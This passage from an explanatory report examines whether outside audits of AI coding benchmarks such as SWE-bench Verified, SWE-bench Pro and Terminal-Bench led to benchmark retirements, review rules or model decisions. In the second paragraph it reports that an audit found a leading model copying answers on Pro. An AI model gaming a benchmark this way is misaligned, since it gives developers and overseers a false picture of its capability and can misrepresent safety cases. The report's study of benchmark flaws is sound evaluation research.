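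The audits' influence on benchmark retirements is much less certain. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified eight months after Brand and Denain's audit and more than a year after York University's. It cited contamination and broken tests, relying on its own review. CAIS cited the approaching ceiling when it moved to Pro. These reasons overlap because broken tasks lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach, which makes a benchmark seem exhausted sooner. Verified might well have been dropped in 2026 even without the outside audits.

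The timing is more suggestive for Pro. Artificial Analysis dropped it about three weeks after Datacurve's audit, for the reason Datacurve had given, and adopted Datacurve's test, which is good circumstantial evidence that the audit influenced the decision. Gabor's audit led to no visible change for more than four months, although OpenAI then confirmed his main complaint about the tests. Unlike Gabor, who showed that many tasks were poor and could only ask people not to use them, Datacurve showed that a leading model was copying answers and had a replacement ready.

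Outside groups' checklists have had some practical influence. Buchanan and colleagues based their review rules on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues, but reduced its 43 checks to three kinds of fault, each linked to a kind of repair. They had found a few such labels more useful to maintainers than broad judgements about validity. Terminal-Bench, a major benchmark, now uses a version of the process when it reviews tasks.

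Evidence that an audit changed a decision about an AI model is much harder to find. Koyejo argues that flawed benchmarks have a huge influence on the industry. Stanford HAI's article suggests that they could lead developers to fund weaker models or hold back good ones, but gives no examples. OpenAI uses coding scores in safety and deployment decisions, and its July post warns that faulty tests can misrepresent a safety case. The post doesn't name any decision that the broken tasks in Pro affected.
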